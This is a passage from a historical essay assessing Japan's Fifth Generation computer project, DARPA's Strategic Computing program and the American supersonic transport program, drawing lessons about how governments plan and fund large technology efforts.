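One commercial processor was therefore three to twelve times as fast as one PIM processor. In theory, 68 of the DEC processors would have matched the 512 in a full PIM/p. The comparison somewhat favors the workstations, because their chips were newer and this version of KLIC did not have to coordinate several processors.

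Chikayama's group ran a fairer test by putting KLIC on a PIM/p. The original KL1 system used the machine's special features, while KLIC used only simple instructions of the kind a standard compiler produces. The two were about equally fast on average, which Chikayama had not expected. He suspected that being prepared for parallel work and storing data less compactly had slowed the original. Even so, the special features had increased single-processor speed much less than their designers had hoped.

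The PIMs' special hardware may have been more useful for communication. The PIMs had their own networks, whereas KLIC relied on general-purpose software to pass messages between machines. *The Evaluation of Parallel Inference Machines* (Kumon and Hatazawa, 1994) found that KLIC's performance across machines depended wholly on that software.

Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, explains that specialized hardware struggled because general-purpose machines became fast enough to match it by the time engineers had finished building it. He still expected specialized machines to win eventually. A public program that builds such a machine therefore depends on how fast the rest of the industry improves as well as on its own design, and the industry improved too fast for MITI's machines to keep an advantage.

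### Moving the software to ordinary computers

In 1992 MITI decided to give ICOT's software away, which was unusual for a national project. Few people could run it, because ICOT had written all its major programs in KL1 for its own operating system, which ran only on ICOT's machines. Those machines offered no other high-level language, so their users could not move existing software to them. ICOT also had a small KL1 system for Unix, the standard operating system among researchers, but it was suitable only for learning the language.

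MITI therefore paid for a follow-on project from April 1993 to March 1995. Its main product was KLIC, which translates KL1 programs into C, a language that almost any computer can run programs in. KLIC ran about twice as fast as a widely used Prolog system on standard benchmarks, partly because it didn't have to backtrack. A version for several processors followed in September 1994.

Much of the rest of the project did not survive the move. ICOT's own staff fell from 90 researchers to 40, about 20 of them new recruits, because many of the original researchers returned to their companies. Company staff fell from 500 to 50. ICOT also dropped many of its more than 50 research themes. ICOT's *Notices for IFS KL1 Program Execution on KLIC* warned users that the large programs relied heavily on the old operating system and were "fairly difficult" to move. By the end of 1994, more than 2,100 people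 had copied more than 12,000 files, and dozens of universities were teaching with KLIC. That is respectable for academic software but very little for what the planners had imagined as the next generation of computers.

The follow-on cost 2.6 billion yen, about 5% of what MITI had spent on the main project, so ICOT could probably have afforded a good portable version years earlier. General-purpose parallel machines came onto the market only around the end of the main project, so there was nowhere else to run the largest programs. But a portable version for single workstations would have let outsiders try the language while ICOT could still learn from their complaints. ICOT also found its parallel methods hard to change because it had built them so deeply into the PIMs' system, which led Chikayama to conclude that "extensibility and modifiability should be put above bare efficiency".

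### Did the project fail?

Many of the best-known early verdicts come from a workshop that ICOT held in June 1992. The organizers asked researchers who had collaborated with ICOT, and had good reasons to want it to continue, to evaluate it. Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, describes the event as "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present, conducted by the "Logic Programming Mafia". Shapiro belonged to the group himself, since his language had led to KL1. The speakers had little to gain from criticizing ICOT, so their criticisms deserve more weight than their praise. Most speakers thought the hardware less important in the long term than the software, and some called the hardware spending a mistake.

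Shapiro thought that ICOT had reached its technological goals. But he and others who believed in the project had hoped that after ten years the superiority of logic programming would be beyond doubt and commercial applications would be well under way. In his view, ICOT had shown that the approach was practical but had not shown its "conclusive superiority". He attributed this partly to lack of time, but more to the fact that ICOT's researchers had developed the applications themselves instead of leaving that to people who needed them.

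Hervé Gallaire, who had directed a similar laboratory for three European computer makers, agreed about the science. In *Report on FGCS Project*, he says he had never believed in the grandest parts of the plan but had expected to see some actual use. He found little, even among the Japanese manufacturers that had supplied the staff. He suggested that ICOT write something as ordinary as a payroll package and compare its development time, maintenance and running costs with those of existing systems, a kind of comparison ICOT still needed to make after ten years. A committee appointed by MITI also rated the results highly as research, but thought them too far from the market's needs for companies to sell within a few years.

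The choice may still have been reasonable in 1981. Treleaven (1992), in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, argues that there was no alternative to logic at the time, and that neural networks were "a good seven years away". The committee had other projects on its list, including supercomputers, but they were hardly rival paradigms for AI. Treleaven's argument supports the original choice better than it supports keeping to it. By Treleaven's estimate, neural networks were becoming a serious option around the start of the final stage, when MITI had yet to spend 45% of the money.

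Gallaire, however, also defends keeping to logic programming. He would advise a new center to stick to one type of technology, especially when little is known about it, because researchers then see the same problem from different but related angles. His example is work on running KL1 in parallel, which also helped people design databases of knowledge. This argument makes sense if the purpose is to learn about logic programming, but it is much less convincing if the purpose is to find the best way to build intelligent computers, because a center that works on one approach learns little about the others.

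People who studied the project later disagreed mostly about its purpose. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that the project never aimed to make Japanese industry more competitive. They judge it as basic research for the international community and conclude that it succeeded, partly because the research it started continued without government money. Odagiri, Nakamura and Shibuya (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, find that it spread knowledge widely. They also think that bringing company researchers together at a temporary institute worked well in Japan, where researchers seldom changed employers, but they doubt that the project can be a model for later ones. The two papers share two authors, so their assessments are not independent.

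The project's effect on people is easier to document than its effect on industry. Between 1991 and 1993, about 30 of its researchers moved to major universities, many with doctorates based on their project work. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* credits the project with training a generation in areas where Japan had been weak, and with prompting research into concurrent logic languages that continued after ICOT ended.

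Garvey (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Fifth Generation*, makes the most thorough case against calling the project a failure. He describes it as the first large national AI project free of military influence and corporate profit motives, with open results and a focus on public goods. Although it planned no commercial products, American computer experts portrayed it as an economic threat, and governments across the developed world responded by funding their own AI projects. On this view, people later remembered the project as a failure because they judged it by commercial goals it never had.

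Garvey is largely right about the products. Furukawa's account of the planning also mentions a deliberate turn from competitiveness toward scientific contribution, and MITI gave the software away. But the Japanese side did not entirely separate commercial standards from scientific ones. MITI's own committee considered what companies could sell, and Shapiro's 1982 summary of the goals included systems suitable for the major computer applications of the next decade. Haridi and Sundström thought a project with ten years and borrowed staff could not maximize both its scientific and its industrial output. Garvey's argument also does not change the technical result. ICOT set out to show that logic was the right foundation for AI on parallel machines, and it did not show this even by the standards of basic research.

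In response to Japan's program, the European Commission set up its ESPRIT research program and Britain set up its Alvey program. Treleaven says that collaboration between companies and universities then became the standard form of publicly funded computing research in Europe. The choice of logic programming had little to do with this, because European governments were responding to how Japan organized research and to the prospect of Japanese leadership. An equally ambitious plan based on another technology might well have had the same effect.

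### What the successor changed

MITI launched a ten-year successor, the Real World Computing program, in 1992. Its primary objective was "human-like flexible information processing", according to Otsu (1993), in *Real World Computing program*. Treleaven wrote that the two programs' planning documents would be almost identical if every reference to logic in the Fifth Generation plan were replaced with neural networks.

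After committing to one paradigm and a machine for one language, MITI planned to support several paradigms on a machine that could run many languages. The plan in the United Nations University's *Computational bases* includes neural networks, object-oriented programming and methods based on probability, on the assumption that real applications would combine paradigms. It calls for a general-purpose parallel machine that can run them all, and for separate research on computing with light. Even the special hardware for neural networks had to support many kinds of network, because it was not yet clear which kind was best.

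The planners were as confident about size as before. They wanted a parallel machine with 10,000 processors in the first half of the program and about a million in the second. They also wanted a neural system that would grow from 10,000 neurons to a million. Neural networks at the time were still limited to small applications and took a great deal of computing time to train.

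## What did DARPA's Strategic Computing show about planning a whole field?

The American military tried to advance several parts of computing together, while Japan built computers around one style of programming. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the Pentagon, ran its Strategic Computing program from 1983 to 1993. It spent about $1 billion on the program, on top of its existing computer research budget. The goal was machine intelligence, meaning computers that could see, understand speech and reason well enough to help in battle.

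DARPA's managers drew the plan as a pyramid. Shared equipment and services formed the base, with computer chips above them. Next came new computer designs, most with many processors working at once. Above those was AI software for vision, speech, written English and expert systems, and near the top were three military applications. Better chips would make faster computers possible, which would run more capable software, which would run the applications. The managers meant to develop all the layers at the same time and then connect them.

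In *Strategic Computing* (2002), the main history of the program, Roland and Shiman judge it largely by whether those connections worked. DARPA commissioned their study and later withdrew its funding, so they saw more of the agency's records than most outsiders could and had little reason to flatter it.

All three applications needed expert systems, which imitate a specialist by applying a long list of if-then rules. One rule might be that if fuel pressure is falling while the pump runs normally, a valve may be stuck. Expert systems in 1983 had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 per second. The planners thought an unmanned vehicle would need 6,500 rules and have to apply 7,000 per second. They were therefore much less open-minded about how to make the computers intelligent than about how to build them.

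### A broad base or three products

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, conceived the program. He believed that university research on chips, parallel computers and AI was ready to produce results with proper funding. He called these fields the technology base and expected useful applications to follow from them, but he didn't think anyone could predict what the applications would be or when they would arrive. He compared asking for such predictions to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark what they would find. In his September 1982 proposal, he asked for $648 million to $730 million over six years and left most of the military applications for later.

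Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, liked the research but had to sell it to Congress. He wanted named products, deadlines and interim targets. In September 1983, while Kahn was in the hospital, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a newly recruited computer scientist, rewrite the plan. The new version promised an assistant for Air Force pilots, a robotic reconnaissance vehicle for the Army and a system to help Navy commanders plan operations. These applications now set the requirements for everything below them, whereas progress in Kahn's pyramid had risen from the bottom.

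Cooper was probably right about the politics, although the supposed threat from Japan also helped, as Garvey (2018) describes in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*. But the deadlines created a problem that neither man solved. Application developers had to start designing before the research they depended on was done. They could rely on a predicted advance that might come late, or use equipment already on the market and gain nothing from the rest of the program. Roland and Shiman add that the plan set out what to build at each layer but not how results would pass from one layer to the next.

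### The Pilot's Associate

DARPA and the Air Force wanted the Pilot's Associate to act as an extra crew member. It would have five expert systems, one each to monitor the aircraft's equipment, assess the situation around it, plan the mission, suggest tactics, and communicate with the pilot. The pilot would be able to give it some orders by voice, although cockpit noise limited the planned vocabulary to around fifty words or commands.

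Work on the system itself began in 1986. According to a history of the three applications by the Good Science Project, DARPA awarded $8.8 million to McDonnell Aircraft for a ground-attack version and $13.2 million to Lockheed for an air-combat version. Each company was willing to pay half the development costs because it hoped the work would help it win the contract for the next fighter. Air Force scientists did most of the planning, and the Air Force convened panels of pilots, engineers and AI researchers to guide it.

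The planners saw two main technical risks. The system needed a computer about ten times as powerful as those available, yet small enough for a cockpit, and it needed speech recognition that worked in noise. They expected other parts of Strategic Computing to supply both.

In March 1988 Lockheed demonstrated its version in a simulated cockpit. The system found and dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission when circumstances changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. It needed 180 minutes of computing for 30 minutes of flight, which was six times too slow to use. The managers weren't worried, because much of the software was not yet running on the fastest machines and they expected suitable parallel computers by about 1990. The Air Force was pleased enough to ask for a system that could fly on missions within three years. A second demonstration, in November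 1989, added reasoning from imperfect sensor data and used faster programming languages and computers.

The project nevertheless ended around 1991 without reaching a working cockpit. Computers had improved about as fast as the planners expected, and speech recognition was doing well, but the reasoning software fell short. Each expert system had its own objective, so the pilot sometimes got conflicting advice. Lockheed's engineers made progress by having the software infer what the pilot was trying to do, but the system still could not recognize certain maneuvers and predict accurately where the aircraft would end up. The Air Force's own managers wrote in 1991 that the program "often needed nonexistent technology to implement the design".

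They did not consider this a failure, because one purpose of the project was to find out what research was missing. That is a fair defense of building applications early. But the 1988 demonstration had been a poor guide to whether the system would work. It showed that the software could handle chosen events if it had enough time, which the managers reasonably expected faster computers to provide. It could not show how the software would handle the confusion of real combat, and the project got stuck on that problem.

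### When the demonstration becomes the goal

The Army's Autonomous Land Vehicle was supposed to drive itself by interpreting camera images. Clinton Kelly, who managed the applications, asked researchers how soon computer vision could reach various targets and then made the targets about 20% harder. The researchers objected, and the two sides compromised on a schedule that the researchers still thought too demanding.

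DARPA hired the aerospace company Martin Marietta to build the vehicle, for $10.6 million over 42 months, and hired universities and other companies to develop its vision. It then added a demonstration in May 1985, which the vehicle passed by covering 1,016 meters of road in 1,060 seconds, a slow walking pace. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which was supposed to supply vision methods for parallel computers, did not have its contract by then, so the research at the bottom of the pyramid was starting after the application that was meant to use it.

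Each later demonstration required a higher speed or a harder course. Following a road was much harder than anyone had expected. Dirt on the pavement, shadows and the glitter of pebbles in autumn sunlight confused the vehicle. One road-finding program assumed that the ground was perfectly flat, and another handled hills but not curves. The engineers increasingly wrote software for the next test course instead of for roads in general, and avoided experimental methods that might fail in public.

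DARPA had also promised vision researchers that they could try their own methods on the vehicle, but it was usually busy, with more than 400 test runs in the two months before the June 1986 demonstration. Researchers also couldn't easily transfer their programs to it, because Martin Marietta's computers did not run the operating system that universities used and were not connected to their network. In 1985 Carnegie Mellon University therefore proposed converting vans into its own robotic test vehicles, later named Navlab. The first two would cost less than $1.2 million.

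The Navy's project shows that deadlines need not have this effect. DARPA's contractors installed their planning software next to the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor and ran it on a copy of the live data, while naval officers tried it out and asked for changes. By 1987, some tasks that had taken 15 hours took as little as 90 minutes with the software. Planning was an easier problem than driving or air combat, since a planner can wait an hour for an answer and check it before acting. But the Navy had also agreed early to help pay for the system, whereas the Army saw no urgent need for a robotic vehicle. The naval officers judged the software by whether it helped them with their work, a standard that is much harder to meet with a staged event.

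### Buying machines for researchers

Most American AI researchers in the early 1980s wrote programs in Lisp, a language for manipulating symbols. Lisp ran badly on the large computers they shared, so several companies began selling machines designed for it, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. DARPA decided to buy these machines in bulk and lend them to its researchers.

DARPA's first order, in March 1984, was for 30 Lisp machines from Symbolics and cost $2.76 million, about $92,000 each. Its purchasing agent, a research institute in California, negotiated discounts of 35% to 45% and charged a fee of about 2%. The institute also tested the machines before delivery and once got $495,000 worth of software maintenance for $76,176. By the end of 1985, DARPA had spent more than $8 million on about a hundred of the machines.

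Researchers then stopped wanting Lisp machines. By early 1986, general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun could run both Lisp and other software, and a Lisp machine cost three to four times as much as a workstation even after the discount. DARPA bought 23 Sun workstations in February and had 45 on order by June. One of the Lisp machine companies went out of business in 1987, and Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in 1993. Ordinary computers had overtaken Lisp machines, as they did Japan's logic machines.

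By a rough estimate, DARPA saved $4 million to $7 million by negotiating those discounts, paying $8 million for machines that would otherwise have cost $12 million to $15 million. It could have saved at least another $5 million by waiting about two years, because the same number of workstations would then have cost only $2 million to $2.7 million. However, its researchers would have had to manage with inadequate computers in the meantime, and the program had promised quick results.

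DARPA let the researchers choose the machines, although they knew more about AI than about where computer hardware was heading, and they weren't paying. The Good Science Project, in its history of the purchases, notes that other DARPA managers expected computing power to grow by orders of magnitude within about five years and were funding the research to make it happen. It suggests the agency could have given more weight to its own knowledge. It also contrasts the Lisp machines with MOSIS, a DARPA service that let researchers have their own chips made cheaply by combining many designs in one manufacturing run. MOSIS paid manufacturers for each run and owned little expensive equipment, so it could switch to another manufacturer if one fell behind.

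DARPA required every machine it bought to support Common Lisp, a public standard version of the language. This probably made the mistake with the Lisp machines less damaging, because researchers who used the standard could move their programs to workstations fairly easily, which ICOT's researchers could not do.

### The Connection Machine

The best-known computer to come out of Strategic Computing was the Connection Machine. Danny Hillis, a graduate student at MIT, designed it for AI. A conventional computer keeps its data in one place and processes it in another, and loses time moving it back and forth. Hillis wanted tens of thousands of simple processors, each with a little memory, to carry out the same instruction at the same moment. To smooth a picture, for example, each processor could hold one pixel and average it with its neighbors, so the machine would process the whole picture at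 once.

In 1984 DARPA gave Hillis's company, Thinking Machines, $3 million to build a prototype with about 16,000 processors. The company finished it in May 1985, six weeks early, and had a version with 64,000 processors by the end of the year. The idea was ambitious, but the machine deliberately used ordinary parts, with slow, cheap processors and only air cooling. Customers soon used it for scientific problems such as fluid flow, as well as for AI.

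Thinking Machines struggled to sell its massively parallel computers beyond the government. It sold between 125 and 150 machines by 1994, and Roland and Shiman report that DARPA bought at least 24 of them. According to John Alic's 2003 review of their book, *Computer technology* in Issues in Science and Technology, 90% of the machines went to federal agencies or defense contractors. The company lost $20 million in 1993 and filed for bankruptcy protection in August 1994. It had spent extravagantly and faced strong competitors just as the Cold War ended. Its machines were also hard to program, and many apparently sat idle in laboratories for lack of software. DARPA had shown that a massively parallel computer could work, but sales to its own contractors were weak evidence that anyone else wanted one.

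### How the program treated neural networks

Neural networks were not among the four kinds of AI in the 1983 plan. Despite its name, the Connection Machine wasn't a neural network, since its processors ran ordinary programs. Roland and Shiman mention only that the "new connectionism", a movement inspired by the brain's network of neurons, influenced Strategic Computing in the late 1980s and faded before the program ended.

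MIT's Lincoln Laboratory studied neural networks for DARPA from October 1987 to February 1988 and recommended funding research on them. DARPA then started a separate program for this research, much smaller than Strategic Computing. Strategic Computing also helped neural network research in a way its planners had not intended. Around 1989 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon trained a small neural network on computer-generated pictures of roads and used it to steer Navlab. The network learned from examples to do a job for which Martin Marietta's engineers had needed several hand-written programs.

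DARPA could not have had deep learning decades earlier just by backing the right approach. Garvey notes that the later revival of neural networks relied on vast quantities of data and enormous computing power, and DARPA could not have bought either in 1988. AlexNet, the network that won over many computer vision specialists in 2012, trained for five to six days on two graphics chips that could together perform about 3 trillion operations per second. Strategic Computing's planners hoped to have special-purpose machines capable of 1 billion per second by 1989. At that speed, the same training would have taken about 45 years. The planners also hoped for 1 trillion per second by 1992, but no computer reached that speed until about 1996. AlexNet also learned from 1.2 million labeled photographs, most of which researchers had found on the web, which did not exist in 1988.

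More money could still have paid for better training methods, work on smaller tasks such as reading handwriting, and researchers to stay in the field until computers were powerful enough. Speech recognition is an encouraging precedent. DARPA largely stopped funding it in the mid-1970s, but researchers at Carnegie Mellon, the contractor BBN and elsewhere kept working. They developed statistical models that learned from recordings how likely each sound was to represent a given part of a word. These models were ready to use when DARPA resumed funding in the 1980s, and by 1987 Carnegie Mellon had a system that recognized 1,000 words in real time with more than 90% accuracy. Similar persistence with neural networks might have brought deep learning forward by some years, but probably not by decades.

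### Did spreading the money limit the loss?

Roland and Shiman's verdict on the plan is that "the connection failed". Strategic Computing never produced the machine intelligence it promised, although several of its parts did well on their own.

| Part of the program | Result |
|---|---|
| Parallel computers | Several designs reached the market |
| Speech recognition | Met the original target of 10,000 words |
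| Understanding written English | Exceeded its planned milestones |
| Computer vision | Fell furthest short of its goals |
| General tool for building expert systems | Never worked as planned |
| Navy planning system | In use by 1987 |
| Pilot's Associate | Ended around 1991 without entering service |

DARPA's managers dropped the weaker parts and regrouped the stronger ones under the name "high performance computing". The new goal of solving large scientific problems with very fast computers had little to do with building machines that think. Stephen Squires, who had run the research on computer design, drafted a plan for the change as early as 1987.

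Alic, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that calling the program a failure would be misleading because it mixed research with product development, its goals had to change as researchers learned more, and there are few good measures for anything so varied. He also thought it was too early to judge in 2003, since military systems take 15 to 20 years to enter service. He is right that a single verdict leaves out a lot. The Navy got a useful tool, speech recognition advanced, and the general bet on parallel computing looks good now that AI runs on highly parallel chips. However, those chips came out of computer graphics, and Thinking Machines probably contributed little to them.

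But Alic's argument is a better defense of the research than of the plan. DARPA could have funded speech, chips and parallel computers separately, as Kahn first proposed. Strategic Computing differed in claiming that managers in one office could foresee how a whole field would fit together and schedule the work accordingly, and the evidence is fairly clear that they could not. Judging the program by whatever it achieved, after letting its goals change freely, would also be too generous. Garvey quotes someone at a conference on the program who already considered it a success because "We've got the money".

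Spreading the money limited DARPA's losses in computer design. The agency had learned caution from the ILLIAC IV, an earlier parallel computer that relied on many untried components at once. Gilliam, who writes histories of research organizations, reports that its cost rose from $8 million to $31 million, and that the finished machine had a quarter of the planned processors and a twentieth of the planned speed. Squires therefore divided about $85 million over three years among many projects. By mid-1986 he had 23 at different stages of development, and he generally ended those that had not made enough progress after about two years.

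Several of the 23 failed, but they were cheap and some produced useful work. BBN's Monarch, a parallel computer with many new components, went over its $4.8 million budget. DARPA added $385,000 to finish a first prototype but declined to pay for a larger one, and the project ended in 1989. DARPA also canceled a machine at Columbia University, but Thinking Machines copied the machine's method of reading from many disks at once. At about the same time, the National Security Agency tried to develop a single supercomputer to its own specifications, but gave up in 1988 before building anything.

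DARPA did not show the same caution higher up the pyramid. It hired two young companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to create a general tool for building expert systems. Both companies assumed that a single tool could serve many specialties, so hiring two did not protect DARPA if that assumption was wrong. Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office in 1987, thought it was wrong because he believed that expert systems worked through clever programming for each narrow task, not through any general principle. He told both companies not to expect further support, and both went back mainly to building customized systems for individual clients. A funder who wanted protection would have needed at least one group working on machines that learned from examples.

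## Why did the American supersonic airliner program fail?

In 1963 the American government began developing a supersonic transport (SST), an airliner that would fly faster than sound. Unlike ICOT's computers, the SST had to make a profit. The government would pay most of the development costs, airlines would buy the aircraft, and royalties would repay the taxpayer. Congress ended the program in 1971, after it had cost about $1 billion, and no American SST ever flew.

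President Kennedy announced the program on June 5, 1963, the day after Pan American World Airways disclosed that it had taken options on six Concordes, the supersonic airliners that Britain and France were developing together. As Bugos (1976) explains in *The U.S. Supersonic Transport Program 1961-1971*, the Europeans wanted to stay close to existing technology. They chose an aluminum body, which limited Concorde to about 1,400 miles per hour because friction with the air would overheat the metal at higher speeds. American officials wanted an aircraft good enough to win the market despite arriving later. It would have a titanium body, fly at 1,800 miles per hour and carry 298 passengers, more than twice as many as Concorde.

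Kennedy told Congress that redirecting or ending the program might be justified if engineers could not overcome technical problems, the economics were unsatisfactory, or sonic booms disturbed the public too much.

### The swing wing

The Federal Aviation Agency (FAA), which ran the program, held a design competition. In early 1964 a team of 210 government evaluators studied the first proposals and found none adequate. The FAA kept Boeing, Lockheed and two engine makers in the competition and paid for more design work. On December 31, 1966, it chose Boeing's aircraft, with engines from General Electric.

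Lockheed proposed a fixed, roughly triangular wing, while Boeing proposed one that would pivot in flight. Boeing's wing would extend outward at takeoff, when an aircraft needs a lot of lift at low speed, and sweep back for supersonic flight, when a wide wing causes too much drag. *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971* (Bell, 1974) reports that the evaluators expected Boeing's design to be quieter and more stable near airports, and cheaper to run if it had to fly below the speed of sound over land. Their main precedent for the pivoting wing was the F-111, a much smaller Air Force fighter-bomber. FAA officials discussed building prototypes of two designs but decided that one was enough.

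The pivots made the aircraft too heavy. They had to support its whole weight in flight, so they needed large bearings and a stronger structure around them. An SST has very little weight to spare. Kennedy's original specification called for a 350,000-pound aircraft with a payload of 35,000 pounds. At the same total weight, another 10,500 pounds of structure, only 3% of that total, would have removed 30% of the payload.

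Boeing gave up on the swing wing in October 1968. Its new design had a fixed wing and looked much like Lockheed's losing design. The aircraft now weighed 750,000 pounds, as much as a Boeing 747.

Bugos thinks the FAA chose too early, before anyone knew enough to analyze the designs properly. Building a second prototype as a hedge would have been expensive, though. *U.S. Seeks to Enter the Supersonic Transport Business* (2017), which reproduces a 1967 broadcast script, says it would cost about $1.25 billion to get the first prototype into the air and another $4.5 billion to then get an aircraft into service. Parallel funding works best when prototypes are a much smaller share of the total cost. But the FAA could probably have tested a full-size pivot and wing structure for far less than the price of an aircraft, and kept Lockheed's design in contention until the results came in.

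### Who would pay for it, and who would buy it?

Kennedy capped the government's contribution at $750 million and wanted manufacturers to pay 25% of the costs. Officials hoped this would discourage waste and reveal how much faith the companies had in the aircraft. Within two weeks, General Electric and three other companies said they did not think they could take part on those terms. By the time Boeing won, the manufacturers' share had fallen to 10%.

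The companies' reluctance was hard to interpret. They said that developing an SST would cost more than the companies themselves were worth, which could be true whether or not it was a good investment. Bugos blames the fixed share for driving competitors away and thinks the government should have paid for everything at first, then recovered more from sales. That might have kept more designs in the competition, but officials would have lost one of their few ways to find out whether companies believed in the product.

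The demand forecasts were optimistic. According to the 1967 script, the aircraft industry expected about $40 billion in sales worldwide, or more than a thousand aircraft at the then-expected price of $37 million each. By June 1967, 26 airlines had reserved 112 aircraft, but with refundable deposits of only $200,000 each. The FAA and Boeing then raised the deposit to $750,000 and made it nonrefundable, and airlines reserved just ten more before the program ended. Reservations slowed partly because the most interested airlines had already made theirs, but the earlier reservations were still weak evidence of demand. The FAA also persuaded nine American airlines to put a total of $51 million at risk, a more serious commitment but still only $1 million per aircraft.

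Kennedy's proposal used market estimates from the Stanford Research Institute, which had concluded that "there is no economic justification for an SST program". The expected price of each plane then rose from $10–15 million in 1963 to $60–80 million in 1971, far more than inflation could explain.

### How the sonic boom shrank the market

An aircraft flying faster than sound produces a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a boom. The aircraft produces the wave throughout its supersonic flight, not only when it passes the speed of sound, and people hear the boom across a strip tens of miles wide. Engineers measure the boom's strength as a sudden rise in air pressure, in pounds per square foot.

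The FAA tested public tolerance of sonic booms in Oklahoma City in 1964, when military aircraft produced eight booms a day for five months, at an average of 1.3 pounds per square foot. According to Primack and von Hippel's *The Supersonic Transport*, 73% of the residents polled at the end felt they could learn to live with booms of that strength. But more than 15,000 people had complained, and almost 5,000 had claimed damages for broken glass and plaster. Kennedy's limits for the SST allowed stronger booms, up to 1.5 pounds when cruising and 2 when accelerating. The heavier, fixed-wing Boeing would have produced 2 pounds when cruising and 3.5 when accelerating.

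The FAA nevertheless kept assuming in many of its market studies that SSTs would fly at full speed over land. If they could not, an SST would take about as long as an ordinary jet to fly from New York to Los Angeles, and it would cost much more. *The Supersonic Transport* (Chatham and Huddle, 1971), a study for Congress, noted a tacit understanding that the aircraft would fly supersonically only over oceans, which would remove part of its economic advantage. Dropping the swing wing made this worse, because the evaluators had preferred that design partly for its economy on slow flights over land.

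Two of Kennedy's conditions conflicted for the designers. A larger aircraft could spread its costs over more passengers, but it also made a louder boom. One official told the *New York Times* that the FAA was now "all-out for economics" and no longer cared about the boom. But the boom was also an economic problem, because a louder one left the aircraft fewer routes.

### From Nixon's reviews to the final vote

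President Nixon commissioned two reviews in 1969. Officials on one doubted that the SST could compete with ordinary jets and expected a very high percentage of people to find the booms intolerable. The other, by a panel of outside experts, recommended ending the program. Primack and von Hippel argue that all three of Kennedy's reasons for stopping now applied. Nixon continued anyway, saying he wanted the United States to keep leading the world in air transport, and the government did not release the experts' report until August 1971.

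Meanwhile, opposition had spread from the sonic boom to airport noise and the possibility that exhaust from a fleet of SSTs would damage the ozone layer or change the climate. The Senate voted against funding in December 1970, and both houses did so in March 1971. The House briefly revived the program in May, when estimates for finishing the prototypes ranged from $200 million to $1 billion, but the Senate rejected funding for the last time on May 19.

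Bell surveyed members of Congress who had voted on the SST and concluded that neither the economic nor the environmental arguments alone could have stopped it. People's accounts of their own votes aren't always reliable, but the timing supports his conclusion, since the Senate turned against the program only after environmental groups joined critics who had questioned its economics for years.

### Eads and Nelson's argument

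In 1971 the economists George Eads and Richard Nelson compared the SST with the breeder reactor, the other large American attempt to develop a commercial technology with public money. They argued that government should pay for research and experimental hardware but should not choose a commercial design before the main uncertainties are resolved.

A breeder reactor turns the common form of uranium, which ordinary reactors mostly cannot burn, into plutonium, and produces more fuel than it uses. It costs more to build than an ordinary reactor, so it makes commercial sense only if uranium becomes expensive. As Boudreau recounts in *The American Breeder Reactor*, the United States started up an experimental breeder in 1951 and a pilot plant in 1963, and Nixon made breeders the country's highest research priority in 1971. The government planned a large demonstration plant at Clinch River in Tennessee.

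Eads and Nelson's conclusion depends on several premises, and the evidence for them is uneven. One is that research and experiments can resolve the important uncertainties before the big spending starts. The swing wing supports this premise, since earlier tests could have exposed its engineering problems. Ordinary nuclear reactors are evidence against it. Nelson's *High-Technology Policies* (1984), written for the American Enterprise Institute, describes how small demonstration plants in the United States worked, but the full-size versions developed major problems that the small ones had not shown. Experimental hardware also can't reveal what passengers will pay or what fuel will cost in ten years. Nor was uncertainty the only problem, since the FAA learned a lot about the sonic boom from a fairly cheap test and then did not act on it.

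The argument also assumes that waiting does little harm, and both cases strongly support this. The SST's backers feared that Concorde would take the market, but one of Nixon's panels found in 1969 that this threat was not materializing, and Concorde never did take it. The breeder reactor is an even better test, because Eads and Nelson wrote before the outcome was known. Resources' *A Matter of Breeding* reports that cost estimates for Clinch River rose to more than $3,000 per kilowatt, about five times the price of an ordinary reactor, and that breeders were not cheaper even under pessimistic forecasts of uranium prices. Congress stopped funding the plant in 1983. Waiting would do more harm in an industry where experience lowers costs quickly and the first supplier keeps its lead.

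Another premise is that private companies will develop a technology themselves once it looks profitable. Boeing did this with the 747, which had 196 orders by May 1969, but nobody would finance the supersonic airliner after Congress stopped paying for it. Similarly, German companies worked on breeder reactors as long as the government paid, but put their own money into ordinary reactors, which became competitive on world markets. However, companies can also misjudge what will be profitable. American manufacturers agreed to build the first large commercial reactors at fixed prices and lost money on them.

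Airbus is the hardest case for this premise. European governments chose and subsidized a commercial aircraft, and in 1984 Nelson still expected a low or even negative return. Airbus has since overtaken Boeing in deliveries. But its first aircraft was an ordinary jet for short routes, and its backers settled on the size after long discussions with European airlines. Because this was a commercial choice in a field with few technical unknowns, it counts more against a general ban on governments picking products than against Eads and Nelson's argument.

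Finally, the argument depends on commercial projects being harder to stop than research programs. In a later book, Nelson calls governments' inability to cut their losses perhaps the most serious problem with large projects of this kind, and Nixon's 1969 decision to continue the program is a good example. But research programs also produce advocates. In Germany, scientists at a government-funded nuclear center pushed for a breeder program, while the companies were in no hurry.

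### Was the commitment too weak?

Bugos draws a partly opposite lesson, that the government never committed firmly enough. The program changed directors repeatedly and sometimes survived from month to month on contingency funds. Bell similarly suggests that Boeing might have built the swing wing if its funding had been almost unlimited, like that of the Apollo moon program.

Steadier funding would have helped the engineers, but it would not have made the sonic boom quieter or persuaded airlines to pay more. Bugos's own remedy, firm funding for about three years at a time with a separate decision about production, is also closer to Eads and Nelson's than it first appears. Deciding on production separately might also have reduced the environmental opposition, because opponents objected to the fleet that would follow the two prototypes, which could not have harmed the ozone layer themselves.

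Britain and France committed more firmly than the United States did, and to a more cautious design. Their aircraft, Concorde, first flew in 1969 and carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. It worked well, but only the two countries' national airlines bought it, and taxpayers lost most of what they had spent on development. Nelson concluded that the United States was lucky never to have produced a working SST.

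Concorde is an inexact comparison because it was much smaller, so each passenger had to cover more of the cost of a flight, and because it entered service after the oil price rises of 1973, which nobody could have planned for in 1962. A larger American aircraft might have done better on ocean routes. But Concorde's noise, limited range and high operating costs were foreseeable, and Nixon's advisers had pointed to all three in 1969. Concorde did not have the failed American wing, but it had these other problems and still lost money.

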